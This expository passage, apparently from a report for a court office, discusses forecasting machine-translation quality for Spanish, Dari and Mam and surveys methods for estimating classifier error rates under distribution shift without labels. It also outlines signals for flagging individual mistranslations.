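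But scoring a proxy model requires reference translations in the new language, so the method saves computing time, as intended, but not the work of a human translator. One of the proxies was the larger model before its final training. For NLLB, that proxy alone reduced the error from 12.9 to 5.4 points, while a small model trained from scratch reduced it only to 11.8. Most of the improvement came from scoring a model very close to the one whose performance was being predicted. An office that has reference translations and access to the tool can test the tool directly.

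Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, found something similar with school mathematics. They wrote the same 100 problem templates in 15 languages, filled each with different names and numbers, and gave the problems to dozens of versions of openly available models. Their formula predicted a model's accuracy from its size, whether it reasoned step by step before answering, the number of web pages in the language and the language's grammatical distance from English. For a language left out of the fit, the error was 6.0 percentage points. Adding results from ten templates in that language reduced the error to 4.2.

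The formula was much better at predicting which languages are hard in general than which model will struggle with which language. The language measurements explained 92% of the variation between languages but only 23% of the variation specific to particular combinations of model and language. For example, the formula predicted that Apertus-70B would solve 75% of the problems in English, but the model solved only 23%. Several large models also did much worse in Estonian than predicted. A buyer could therefore be fairly confident that Mam is harder than Spanish, but much less confident that a particular product follows the usual pattern. Mathematics is useful for comparing languages because the right answer is the same in all of them, but these errors may be larger or smaller in translation.

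One could also predict a model's translation scores from its ability in each language separately. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) fitted a linear formula to do this for 18 languages and found that most measures of single-language ability were strong predictors. One measure was less informative because models scored high on it while still translating poorly. This approach could help where bilingual reviewers are scarce, because someone who reads only Mam could judge a model's Mam.

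### Translation quality in 2026

Large gaps in translation accuracy between languages existed before current models. In 2021, Breena Taira and colleagues reported that Google Translate's versions of hospital discharge instructions were accurate 94% of the time in Spanish and 55% of the time in Armenian. Current models are better and cover many more languages, so those figures should not go into a forecast today, but the gaps remain.

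Alastruey and colleagues provide the broadest recent figures. They group languages by the number of translated text pairs, mostly single sentences, available for training. The table shows their 8-billion-parameter model's scores on a general test set covering 275 languages. The scores use chrF++, which measures the overlap in character and word sequences between the model's translation and a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

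| Translated pairs available | Into English | From English |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 million | 65.1 | 60.7 |
| 1 million to 50 million | 53.5 | 45.8 |
| 40,000 to 1 million | 38.7 | 30.8 |
| 1,000 to 40,000 | 27.6 | 18.8 |
| Fewer than 1,000 | 21.6 | 12.6 |

Scores fall with each step down, and they are lower from English than into English. Comparisons within the "Into English" column are more reliable because these measures do not work equally well for every output language. Both the group averages and the size of the drop also depend on the test. On another widely used collection, which covers different languages and text, the same model scored 48.3 into English for languages with 1,000 to 40,000 pairs, rather than 27.6.

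Some languages also perform differently from the rest of their group. A few with hardly any translated text did well, probably because they closely resemble a language that has plenty. Others with more than a million pairs did badly, perhaps because the text was of poor quality or covered only a narrow subject. A forecast for Mam based only on the amount of text could therefore be too optimistic or too pessimistic.

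Human ratings make these scores easier to interpret. Bilingual raters scored translations in 57 directions on a scale where 5 is perfect and 4 is really good. An average above 2.5 means roughly that the core meaning comes across in most sentences. Meta's models averaged 4.0 between languages with at least a million pairs, 3.3 from languages with less text into those with more, and 3.0 in the opposite direction, where the strongest competing model averaged 1.6. That is substantial progress, but an average of 3.0 is still far below what a court document requires. In three directions, including Spanish into Tzotzil, a Mayan language of Mexico, raters gave most translations from both systems the lowest possible rating.

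Alastruey and colleagues also estimate that their model conveys the core meaning when translating into English from 440 languages, about twice as many as Meta's older NLLB model. That estimate rests on Bible translations, the only text available in so many languages. The Bible covers few subjects, often in old and formal language, and most models have probably been trained on its verses. A model that does well on the Gospel of John may do much worse on a request to postpone a hearing. The comparisons also include only openly available models, so a commercial tool could do better or worse.

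The Mizo benchmark does cover legal text. Singh and colleagues had professional translators translate English judgments of the Gauhati High Court and the Supreme Court of India into Mizo, which has about 830,000 speakers. Most earlier translated text in Mizo was religious or came from the web. The researchers tested a 1.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB, small by current standards, on 1,000 sentences. The model scored 20.3 BLEU as released and 27.5 after further training on 11,522 sentence pairs from the judgments. The gain fits Khiu and colleagues' finding that text from the right domain makes a large difference.

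Within these judgments, the score depended heavily on the type of sentence. The retrained model scored 34.1 on sentences with abbreviations, 32.2 on those with statute names, 26.3 on those with names of people and places, 21.1 on general legal prose and 19.7 on sentences with legal terms. A single forecast for all legal text would miss this 14-point spread. A lawyer's letter full of statute names could score very differently from a personal letter about a dispute, even though both are legal documents.

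Part of the spread comes from the measure itself. Singh and colleagues point out that BLEU gives credit for copying even when the resulting sentence is not really a translation. Abbreviations and statute names usually stay in English in a Mizo translation, so a model can match the reference by copying them. Human translators also nearly always keep words such as "court" and "affidavit" in English, but they usually translate "accused" and "conviction". In the 230 sentences with legal terms, the model left a term in English 50 times where the translator had used a Mizo word, and used a Mizo word 19 times where the translator had kept the English.

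There is less evidence for the languages common in asylum cases. Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation* describes a 2025 test with the research organization Taraaz. Eight linguists made 655 evaluations of answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small to questions refugees ask about subjects such as healthcare and asylum procedures. All three models did worse in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Kurdish Sorani than in English, with the largest gaps in Kurdish Sorani and Pashto. One linguist reported that some of the Kurdish output was complete nonsense.

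The test used answers to questions, not translations of documents, so it cannot provide an error rate for asylum statements. Newer models have also replaced all three that were tested. The order of the languages is still useful for a forecast, and it matches what one would expect from the amount of text available in each. The test also shows that changing the language can change the substance of an answer. When someone described chest pain, night sweats and weight loss, and said they could not see a doctor because they were undocumented, Gemini sometimes refused in English to list herbal remedies and advised medical care, but it never refused in Arabic, Pashto or Kurdish.

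### A forecast for the office's letters

Spanish is among the languages with the most translated text, so the court office can expect high average translation quality. Quality is less certain for photographed handwritten letters from people without a lawyer. Software has to read the page before translating it, and the letters may contain informal spellings or English legal abbreviations like those that caused trouble in California. The office should list these letters as a separate use and test them separately.

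Performance on Dari is harder to forecast. Dari is close to the Persian of Iran, which has much more digital text, so a model may do better on Dari than the amount of Dari text would suggest. But good results in Iranian Persian wouldn't show whether the model can handle Afghan terms for offices, documents and places. A reasonable forecast is that the model will do worse on Dari than on Spanish but better than on Mam, with a wide margin of error. The office can't assume that performance on Dari will match the average for other languages with a similar amount of text.

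Mam was one of 20 languages that Alastruey and colleagues chose for an extra experiment because their model had done badly on them. Across the 20 languages, the model's chrF++ scores averaged 29.9 for translation into English and 24.1 for translation from English. After further training, and with similar translated examples added to each request, the averages rose to 36.7 and 29.3. Mam's own scores may be higher or lower, but the expected quality is still far below that for Spanish. The office should not send machine-translated replies in Mam, and it should not act on a machine translation of a Mam letter until someone who reads Mam has checked it.

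The office could also translate Mam into Spanish first. Alastruey and colleagues note that speakers of Indigenous languages often know the main language of their country better than English, which makes Spanish a practical choice for commissioning translations and tests. For some languages, such as Aguaruna in Peru, machine translation also scored higher into Spanish than into English, possibly because of more training text or a more lenient measure. Translating the Spanish into English can add errors, so the office would have to test the full process from Mam to English.

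### Why an average score does not predict critical errors

The forecast ranks Spanish, Dari and Mam, but it cannot predict critical error rates like those the office's bilingual reviewers found, because BLEU and chrF++ only measure overlap with a reference translation. Changing a single word can reverse a sentence's meaning while barely affecting the overlap.

Suppose the reference translation is "She was not present at the hearing". One system produces "She was present at the hearing", and all six of its words occur in the reference. Another correctly produces "She did not attend the hearing", but only four of its six words occur in the reference. The first translation gets the higher score for word overlap, even though its error could cause the woman to lose her case.

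In Singh and colleagues' Mizo results, for example, the model's choice of word changed the legal meaning in 5 of the 230 sentences with legal terms. In one case, it translated "accused" with a word that means "troublemaker". Correcting all five would hardly have changed the average score over 1,000 sentences. The 50 terms the model left in English probably lowered the score much more, although readers can notice them more easily.

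Averages also don't show how errors are distributed. Two tools could both score 40 on letters in Dari. One might make small style mistakes in every letter, while the other translates most letters well but gets the date of a hearing wrong in one out of ten. Only the second puts people at risk of missing a hearing, but an accurate forecast of the average score would be the same for both.

The measurements that predict average quality may not predict this kind of error either. Enevoldsen and colleagues compared accuracy on the original mathematics problems with accuracy on versions with different names and numbers. Accuracy was 3.1 percentage points lower on the new versions on average, with drops ranging from 1.7 points in English to 5.5 in Russian. The size of the drop had no clear relation to the amount of text in a language or its distance from English. Names and numbers often matter most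 in a court document, but a mathematics test is only indirect evidence about translating them.

In principle, a forecaster could replace the average score in the regression with the rate of critical errors. This would require past error rates for many languages and document types, and qualified people would have to check a large number of translations to measure each rate. The studies above used overlap scores or answers to mathematics problems instead. An office that needs a critical error rate for its own translated letters therefore has to check a sample of them.

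## Estimating the error rate when no correct answers are available

The court office has few people qualified to check a sample of letters. Estimating the error rate from the new letters and the tool's output would take less of their time. Researchers have developed many methods for this, mostly for classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of categories. The office's letter-sorting tool is a classifier, so it makes a better example than the translator. Suppose the office has 1,000 old letters whose correct categories it knows, and 1,000 new ones that the tool has sorted but nobody has checked.

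### Why every estimate rests on an assumption

Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 new letters ask for more time to pay a fine. The tool correctly files 190 of them under "requests to the judge", and it files 900 of the 1,000 letters correctly overall. Now suppose the legislature had handed these decisions to the clerk's office a week earlier. The letters are the same, word for word, and the tool sorts them as before, with the same confidence. But those 190 letters now belong in another category, so the tool's accuracy is at most 72% instead of 90%. Any formula that uses only the old letters, the new letters and the tool's output will give the same estimate in both situations, so it must be wrong in at least one of them.

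Garg and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose someone knew the exact source distribution, p_S(x, y), and exactly how often each input occurs in the target data, p_T(x). They could still work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target data only if some assumption about the shift left a single possibility for p_T(y|x), the right answers for the new inputs. Collecting more unlabeled letters doesn't remove the need for that assumption, because it only improves the estimate of p_T(x). In general, finding out how often a classifier is right is as hard as finding the best possible classifier.

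Even if the office can rule out changes in the law, it still has to know which kind of shift occurred to estimate the error rate. Suppose a simple tool files a letter as a request to postpone whenever the letter mentions illness. Of 100 old letters, 20 were requests to postpone, and 16 of those mentioned illness. So did 8 of the other 80 letters. The tool therefore misfiled 12 letters, missing 4 requests and wrongly filing 8 other letters as requests. This month, 66 of 100 letters mention illness.

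Either of two changes could explain why exactly 66 of the 100 letters mention illness. The first is that more people are ill, but a letter mentioning illness is as likely as before to be a request to postpone (covariate shift). The tool then misfiles a third of the 66 letters and about 2 of the other 34, for an error rate of about 24%. The second is that the court has scheduled more hearings, so 80 of the 100 letters are requests to postpone, with the usual mix of reasons (label shift). The tool then misfiles 16 of those 80 and 2 of the other 20, for an error rate of 18%.

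In each case the calculation reweights the errors on the old letters:

covariate shift: error rate = average over old letters of [p_T(x) / p_S(x)] · 1[f(x) ≠ y]

label shift: error rate = average over old letters of [p_T(y) / p_S(y)] · 1[f(x) ≠ y]

Here 1[f(x) ≠ y] is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Garg and colleagues use a similar example with bell curves to show that no single method can be right under both kinds of shift. The methods below differ mainly in their assumptions, and it is often hard to tell in advance whether these will hold.

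### Estimates from the tool's confidence

A classifier usually computes a raw score, called a logit, for each category. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 100%. If the tool gives a letter 80% for "request to postpone", 15% for "new evidence" and 5% for "change of address", it files the letter as a request to postpone with a confidence of 80%.

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the average confidence on the new letters:

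estimated accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ fⱼ(xᵢ),

where n is the number of new letters and fⱼ(xᵢ) is the probability of category j for letter i. If confidence averages 86%, the estimate is 86%. This is right only if the tool is calibrated on the new letters, meaning that its stated confidence agrees with how often it is right. Many neural networks are overconfident. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by a number T that makes the confidence fit the results on the old letters as well as possible. In Garg and colleagues' tests on newly collected versions of ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs, this correction reduced the average error of the estimate from 18.1 percentage points to 6.0. But a tool that is calibrated on old letters may not be calibrated on new ones.

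The difference of confidences requires somewhat less. It starts from the known accuracy on the old letters and subtracts the drop in confidence:

estimated accuracy = source accuracy + (average confidence on new letters − average confidence on old letters).

If the tool has 90% accuracy and 95% confidence on the old letters, and 86% confidence on the new ones, its estimated accuracy on the new letters is 90 + (86 − 95) = 81%. This estimate works even if the tool is overconfident, as long as it is overconfident by the same amount on both sets of letters. The estimate will be too high if the tool starts making new kinds of mistakes and its confidence stays high.

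Garg and colleagues' own method, average thresholded confidence, counts letters instead of averaging their confidence. Let s(x) be the tool's confidence in letter x. (The method can also use negative entropy, Σⱼ fⱼ(x) log fⱼ(x), which takes into account how the tool spreads the remaining probability over the other categories.) The office chooses a threshold t so that

share of old letters with s(x) < t = error rate on old letters,

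and then applies the same threshold to the new letters:

estimated error rate = share of new letters with s(x) < t.

Suppose the tool sorted 90 of 100 old letters correctly. The office sets the confidence threshold so that 90 of those 100 letters score above it, say at 0.72. If 70 of 100 new letters score above 0.72, the estimated accuracy is 70%. But if the tool was confident but wrong on 15 of those 70, and wrong on all 30 letters below the threshold, only 55 letters are in the right category and the estimate is 15 points too high.

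The estimate can be exact even if the threshold doesn't perfectly separate correctly sorted letters from wrongly sorted ones. The number of correctly sorted letters equals the number above the threshold, minus the wrongly sorted ones above it, plus the correctly sorted ones below it. The office chose the threshold so that the last two numbers were equal for the old letters, and the estimate for the new letters is exact if they are equal again. In the example they aren't, because 15 wrongly sorted letters are above the threshold and no correctly sorted ones are below it.

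Suppose the sorting tool looks at both the wording of a request and the letterhead, because one law firm's letters were nearly always requests to postpone. If the firm starts writing about other matters, the tool's accuracy falls. Garg and colleagues prove that thresholded confidence tracks this drop correctly for a simplified classifier with one reliable clue, like the wording, and one misleading clue, like the letterhead. They also show that the accuracy estimate can be too high if the reliable clue changes too, for instance because the most clearly worded letters disappear.

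Their experiments also show that the method's accuracy depends on the kind of shift. With temperature scaling and the entropy score, its estimates were off by an average of 0.8 points on the newly collected ImageNet photographs. The average error was much larger when the target data contained subgroups that were absent from training, as if the sorting tool had learned to recognize a "request to postpone" only from letters about illness and was then given letters about childcare. On one such test, Nonliving-26, the average error was 18.3 points, compared with about 30 points for the other methods.

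### Estimates from agreement between models

The office could also compare several tools. In the simplest version, a developer trains two copies of a classifier on the same data from different random starting points and measures how often they disagree on the new letters. If they disagree on 12% of the letters, the estimated error rate is 12%. The estimate excludes mistakes that both copies make in the same way.

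Agreement-on-the-line, which Christina Baek and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses more models and corrects for shared mistakes. It builds on an earlier observation about groups of models tested on the same two datasets. When researchers plot each model's accuracy on the target data against its accuracy on the source data, the points often lie close to a straight line. The line is straighter on the probit scale, which converts a percentage into a position on the normal bell curve. On this scale 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. Writing Φ⁻¹ for the conversion,

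Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b.

Without labels for the target data, nobody can find a and b from this equation. But the rate at which two models agree often follows a line with almost the same a and b, and measuring agreement requires no labels:

Φ⁻¹(agreement on target data) = a · Φ⁻¹(agreement on source data) + b.

The office would run several sorting tools on the old and new letters, record how often each pair of tools agrees, fit the line to those numbers and apply it to each tool's known accuracy on the old letters. Suppose one pair agrees on 93% of the old letters and 84% of the new ones, while another pair agrees on 88% and 75%. On the probit scale, both agreement rates drop by about 0.5, so a is about 1 and b is about −0.5. If a tool is 90% accurate on the old letters, its accuracy is 1.28 on the probit scale. Subtracting 0.5 gives 0.78, which converts back to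 an estimated accuracy of about 78% on the new letters.

The estimate is good if the tools' accuracy on unfamiliar letters follows a straight line when plotted against their accuracy on familiar ones, and agreement between the tools follows the same line. Neither condition holds after a change in the law. If every tool learned the old rules, they will keep agreeing about letters they all misfile. The method also requires a varied set of tools that can all sort the same letters, so an office that has bought only one product can't use it.

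### An upper limit on the error rate

An office deciding whether to keep using a tool may care more about how high its error rate could be than about the most likely rate. Rosenfeld and Garg, in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, derive an upper limit on the error rate. They compared it with earlier methods on 11 image datasets and found that the earlier estimates were usually too optimistic. Thresholded confidence put the error rate at or above its true value in only 28.9% of cases, whereas an estimate that missed equally often in both directions would do so about half the time. The earlier estimates also overstated accuracy by more as the true accuracy fell, so they were least reliable when the classifier was doing badly.

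Their method looks for a plausible set of answers that would make the tool look as bad as possible. It has three ingredients: the tool h, the unknown correct rule y\*, and a second classifier h′, called the critic. For any two of them, the disagreement discrepancy is the rate at which they disagree on target data minus the rate at which they disagree on source data:

Δ(h, h′) = ε_T(h, h′) − ε_S(h, h′).

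Disagreeing with the correct rule is the same as making an error, so the tool's error rate on the new letters is its error rate on the old letters plus Δ(h, y\*). Nobody knows y\* for the new letters. The developer therefore trains the critic to agree with the tool on the old letters and disagree with it as often as possible on the new ones. If the correct rule is no worse for the tool than the critic, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

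target error ≤ source error + Δ(h, h′) + √[(n_S + 4n_T) · ln(1/δ) / (2 · n_S · n_T)].

Here n_S and n_T are the numbers of old and new letters, and the square root allows for the chance that the samples are unrepresentative.

Suppose the sorting tool misfiled 10% of the old letters, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of the old letters and 27% of the new ones, a discrepancy of 25 points. With 1,000 letters in each set and δ = 0.01, the allowance for bad luck is 10.7 points, so the upper limit is about 46%. With 10,000 letters in each set, the allowance shrinks to 3.4 points and the limit to about 38%. A small office will often get a limit too high to be very useful, even if the tool is working well.

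The critic must also be simple, or it could disagree with the tool on every new letter. Rosenfeld and Garg use a linear function of the tool's internal features or of its logits. They argue that the correct rule is unlikely to be worse than the worst simple critic, because nobody chose the correct rule to make the tool fail. With a critic based on logits, the limit held in 98.9% of cases for models trained in the usual ways. However, the limit was on average 14.9 points from the true error rate, compared with 6.7 for thresholded confidence. The limit held in only 75% of cases for models deliberately trained to make source and target data look alike, because that training also makes it harder for the critic to disagree.

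*ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) tightens the limit by accounting for overlap, where source and target data look the same. If an old letter and a new one are nearly identical, training pushes the critic to agree with the tool on the old one and disagree on the new one, which can make the critic more pessimistic than necessary. Mishra and Liu train another classifier to tell old letters from new ones, then weight each new letter by its estimated probability of being new, so disagreement on a letter that looks old counts for less. In their tests, which covered most of the same image datasets and one text dataset, the average gap fell from 15.3 points to 11.9, but the limit held in 93.4% of cases instead of 98.9%.

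Neither version protects against a change in the law. Rosenfeld and Garg assume that the same rule is correct for old and new data. Mishra and Liu's more general formula adds a term λ, the lowest combined error rate that any single rule could have on both. In the fines example, where a fifth of the letters change category, λ would be about 20 points if such letters were equally common in the old mail. Calculating λ requires labels for the target data, so in practice Mishra and Liu set it to zero. The refinement by overlap may make this problem worse, because letters with the same wording before and after an amendment lie in the overlap, where Mishra and Liu assume that the tool does no worse than before.

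### Results by kind of shift

*ODP-Bench*, by Yu and colleagues, is the broadest comparison of these methods, covering 29 datasets, 10 methods and 1,444 trained models. The 10 methods include thresholded confidence, difference of confidences and agreement-on-the-line, but not average confidence or the disagreement bound.

The benchmark measures whether a method ranks models correctly. For each dataset, Yu and colleagues ranked the models by estimated performance and by true accuracy, then calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. A method that estimated accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% for three models whose true accuracies were 60%, 50% and 40% would score 1. A high correlation can therefore help an office choose between tools, but it doesn't mean that the estimated error rate is close to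 the true one.

The table gives results for ten of the datasets. The last column shows how many methods had a correlation above 0.7, the level that Yu and colleagues call effective.

| What changed | Dataset | Thresholded confidence | Agreement-on-the-line | Difference of confidences | Methods above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial blur and noise | CIFAR-10-C | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 9 of 10 |
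| Image background | NICO++ | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 9 of 10 |
| Year and region of satellite images | FMoW | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.17 | 4 of 10 |
| How the photos were collected | CINIC-10 | 0.71 | 0.79 | −0.08 | 4 of 10 |
| Artistic style | DomainNet | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 2 of 10 |
| Location of wildlife cameras | TerraInc | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0 of 10 |
| Authors of product reviews (text) | Amazon | 0.75 | 0.81 | −0.23 | 2 of 9 |
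| Groups in online comments (text) | CivilComments | 0.81 | 0.82 | −0.10 | 2 of 9 |
| Hair color and sex in portraits | CelebA | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0 of 10 |
| Illness and sex in chest X-rays | CheXpert | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.75 | 1 of 10 |

Most methods work well on artificially damaged images, which earlier studies mainly used to test them. They also work well on NICO++, an exception among the more natural shifts. Yu and colleagues suggest that this is because the pictures' backgrounds change a lot while the right answers change little. Results are much worse for new camera locations and for the last two datasets in the table, where the models are tested on a group that was rare in training.

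Overconfidence probably explains much of the failure on rare groups. Most blond people in CelebA's training photos are women, so the models learn to treat being male as evidence against blond hair. They then classify blond men as not blond, with high confidence. The sorting tool could learn something similar if nearly all the old letters in Mam were requests to postpone. It might then file a change of address in Mam as a request to postpone, with confidence above the threshold.

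Another test by Yu and colleagues supports this explanation. They divided the images in a different dataset by what they showed, such as one kind of animal, and estimated performance separately for each group. These groups contained no strong misleading clue, and the methods did about as well as on the whole dataset. The danger therefore comes from a clue that was reliable for most of the source data but misleads the tool about a particular group, rather than from subgroups themselves.

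Agreement and thresholded confidence were among the four best methods overall, but each failed on many datasets. In a test on one dataset, switching to a larger type of model made most methods less accurate, but not thresholded confidence. An office can't pick a method by its average rank, because it doesn't know which of the tested datasets its own letters resemble.

### What newer methods add

*ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) uses the logits directly, because turning them into probabilities discards information. With two categories, logits of 2 and 0 give probabilities of 88% and 12%, and so do logits of 12 and 10. A tool might be right more often in one case than in the other, but its confidence would be the same in both.

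The method places reference points, called anchors, among the logits of the old letters. Each anchor has a position aⱼ, a strength pⱼ and a value vⱼ that controls how quickly its influence fades. For a letter with logits z, the total influence is

I(z) = Σⱼ pⱼ · exp(−vⱼ² · d(z, aⱼ)²),

where d measures the difference in direction between z and the anchor. Anchors in regions where the tool was usually right have positive strength, and those where it was usually wrong have negative strength. A standard function converts the total into the probability that the letter is in the right category, and the average of these probabilities is the estimated accuracy. If a letter is far from every anchor, the method assumes that the tool is only guessing. With ten categories, such a letter would count as having a 10% chance of being right, even if the tool was confident.

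On two tests with Amazon reviews, the main version of ALSA missed the true accuracy by about 1 point on average, compared with almost 6 for thresholded confidence. It did worse than thresholded confidence on artificially damaged images and on a newly collected version of ImageNet. The review results depend heavily on the setup, since Garg and colleagues had reported an average error of only 1.6 points for thresholded confidence on Amazon reviews. ALSA requires the tool's logits, so an office would need the vendor's cooperation.

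*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces FRAP, a method that compares the output of the tool under test with that of a large general-purpose image model. The methods based on confidence use only the tool's output, so they can miss errors that the tool makes with high confidence. FRAP first adjusts the general model's confidence to a scale similar to the tool's, by minimizing the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their probabilities. It then mixes the two sets of probabilities, giving more weight to whichever model is more confident about the image. An image gets a high score if the tool's probabilities match this mixture, and FRAP uses a threshold from the source data to turn the scores into an estimated error rate.

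For example, the sorting tool might give a letter 90% for "request to postpone" and 10% for "new evidence". If the second model gives 80% and 20%, the mixture is about 85% and 15%, and the score is 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.78. If the second model gives 20% and 80%, the mixture is 57% and 43%, and the score drops to 0.56. The score may then fall below the threshold even though the tool was 90% confident.

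FRAP's average error across 18 image tests was 6.5 points, compared with 6.7 for the best competing method and about 8.5 for thresholded confidence. It was the most accurate method on 6 of the 18. It is less clear how much of this accuracy comes from the second model's knowledge. When Li and colleagues replaced that model's output with random probabilities, the average error rose only to 8.1 points. FRAP did badly on handwritten digits, with an error of 12.4 points compared with 2.0 for average confidence. Li and colleagues attribute FRAP's uneven results to the limits of the general model. A second model that reads Spanish well but hardly knows Mam would probably help with some of the office's letters but not others. If it learned from text written before an amendment, it would repeat the sorting tool's outdated answers.

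Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, need no target data at all, so an office could use their method before the new letters arrive. It measures whether a model gives similar outputs for inputs that mean the same thing. For the sorting tool, the office would pair up old letters that make the same request and compare them with random pairs:

STAMP = 1 − (average squared difference in output within matching pairs) / (average squared difference within random pairs).

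If the averages are 0.1 and 0.5, the score is 0.8. A higher score means the output depends more on the content of a letter and less on features like its layout. The score ranks tools but does not give an error rate.

Mahbub and Biswas tested STAMP on 44 models that read chest X-rays, pairing consecutive images of the same patient. The rank correlation between STAMP scores and the models' performance was between 0.84 and 0.86 on three outside datasets. It was only 0.31 on a fourth, which covered a single disease, and rose to 0.66 when they calculated the score for that disease alone. Averaged over the four, STAMP ranked the models better than thresholded confidence or agreement-on-the-line, which both use target data. But on the three datasets with good results, the models' ordinary test scores on the source data predicted outside performance about as well as STAMP did. STAMP did help identify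 models that performed better or worse than expected from their test scores. The theory behind STAMP assumes that the right answer for a given input stays the same, and Mahbub and Biswas list a change in the right answers as one of the method's failure modes.

### Evidence from text, and what translation would require

Most of this evidence comes from images. Rosenfeld and Garg, Li and colleagues, and Mahbub and Biswas tested their methods on images alone, and 27 of the 29 datasets in *ODP-Bench* are image collections. The text experiments in these studies use the same two English datasets. Amazon asks a model to predict a star rating from a product review, with different reviewers in the source and target data. CivilComments asks whether an online comment is toxic. Garg and colleagues report these average errors, in percentage points, for a small language model called DistilBERT:

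| Method | Amazon | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| Difference of confidences | 2.3 | 11.0 |
| Disagreement of two copies | 17.9 | 16.7 |
| Thresholded confidence | 1.6 | 7.1 |

(The first two rows include temperature scaling.) Thresholded confidence had the lowest error on both datasets, and it also ranked models fairly well on both in *ODP-Bench*. It's a reasonable first choice for a tool that sorts letters. Still, an estimate that is off by 7 points is a serious problem when the error rate may be 10%. Product reviews and online comments are also very different from court mail in several languages. The office could look into any sudden rise in the monthly estimate of the error rate, but a stable estimate wouldn't show that the tool is working well, especially after new legislation.

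None of these experiments tested a large language model. If the office used one to sort letters, it could apply the formulas unchanged, provided the vendor disclosed the probability of each category, but the experiments don't show whether the estimates would be as accurate. Mishra and Liu leave large language models to future work and note that these would require definitions of disagreement and overlap that go beyond classification.

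Translation raises the same problem, because a translation is not simply right or wrong. The office would first have to decide what counts as an error, and it could count a translation as wrong only if it contains a critical error. Its reviewers found critical errors in 32 of the 1,000 old letters, so to use thresholded confidence, the office would set the threshold so that 32 of the old translations score below it. If 82 of next month's 1,000 translations scored below that threshold, the estimated rate of critical errors would be 8.2%.

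The office would also need a suitable score. The natural choice is the average logarithm of the probabilities that the model gave to the word fragments it wrote:

s(x) = (1/m) Σₖ log p(wₖ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁, x),

where m is the number of fragments and wₖ is the k-th fragment. Averaging keeps long letters from scoring lower merely because they are long. But this score measures how predictable the wording is, which is different from whether the meaning is right. If "postponed" and "adjourned" are equally good translations, the model may give each of them 45%, and the score falls although neither choice would be an error. A fluent hallucination, on the other hand, can score well.

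A single threshold for all languages would also mostly reflect the Spanish letters. Separate thresholds would avoid this, but the one for Mam would depend on only 20 letters. Moving one letter across the threshold would change the estimated error rate by 5 percentage points.

Methods based on agreement need a rule for when two translations agree. Word-by-word comparison, like overlap scores such as BLEU, penalizes harmless rewording and gives little weight to a missing "not". The office could count two translations as agreeing if they would lead a clerk to take the same action, but a person or a system would have to judge every pair. The disagreement bound would be even harder to adapt, because its critic chooses from a fixed list of categories, and no such list exists for possible translations.

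## Flagging individual translations that are likely to be wrong

Quality estimation scores each translation separately, while an error rate for the month's mail can't identify which letters were mistranslated. If the scores are reliable, the court office can send the worst translations to someone who reads the language.

### One wrong pronoun and six signals

Suppose an asylum statement in Dari includes the sentence *ān shab dar khāna budam*, "I was at home that night". Dari often leaves out the word for "I", so only the ending of the verb, *-am*, shows who was at home. The translator writes "We were at home that night", the same kind of error as in the Pashto case. "We were" would be *budem*, which has one more letter than *budam* in Dari script. (The scores in this example are made up.)

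The easiest signal to obtain is the probability that the translation software assigned to each word it produced. Suppose the correct first word is "I", but the software gave "We" 0.45 and "I" 0.40, then gave each of the five later words 0.90. The geometric mean per word is 0.80 for the wrong translation and 0.79 for the right one. Translation software selects for likely outputs, so a wrong translation often has a higher probability than the right one. The 0.45 for "We" could serve as a warning if the software showed the probability of each word, but a harmless choice between two synonyms also produces low probabilities.

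Variation across repeated translations is a second signal. The office could have the system translate the sentence ten times with some randomness. In one version, called Monte Carlo dropout, the software switches off a random part of the network each time. If six translations begin with "We" and four with "I", someone should check the pronoun. But this method misses mistakes that the system makes every time, because all ten translations will agree. *Fact over Fiction* (Obeysekara and Jayatilleke, 2026), a study of translation from Sinhala into English, mentions an earlier test in which Monte Carlo dropout agreed less well with human ratings for this pair than for languages with more text.

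Cross-lingual sentence similarity compares the translation with the source. A multilingual model such as LaBSE turns each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists in any language. If u is the list for the Dari sentence and v the list for the English one, their similarity is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. This should expose a hallucination about a different subject. However, "I was at home that night" and "We were at home that night" are about nearly the same thing, so they might score 0.91 and 0.90. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke treat only scores below 0.80 as a warning.

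Back-translation means translating the English back into the source language and comparing the result with the original. Here it should give *budem* instead of *budam*, and the applicant, if able to read, could notice the difference without knowing English. Software that only counts matching words would find four out of five, a high score despite the difference.

Back-translation can also hide an error. The California app's mistaken "If you do something to me", translated back with the polite form of "you", becomes *si me hace algo*, which matches the original Spanish exactly. An error in the return translation can also make a correct translation look wrong. This is a particular problem for Mam, because models usually translate into low-resource languages even less well than out of them. For such languages, a mismatch may be more likely to come from the return translation than from the English.

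Trained quality estimation models learn from translations people have rated. COMETKiwi, a widely used one, reads the source and the translation and predicts the rating people would give. It might give a correct translation 84 and a wrong one 82 if most of the wording is correct in both.

The last signal is a grade from a large language model. The office gives the model both texts and asks for a score from 0 to 100, perhaps with guidelines or graded examples. The score might account for the verb ending, or it might be 95 because the English reads well. Asking a more specific question, such as who was at home that night, could help, but the grader would still have to interpret the ending correctly, which the translator failed to do.

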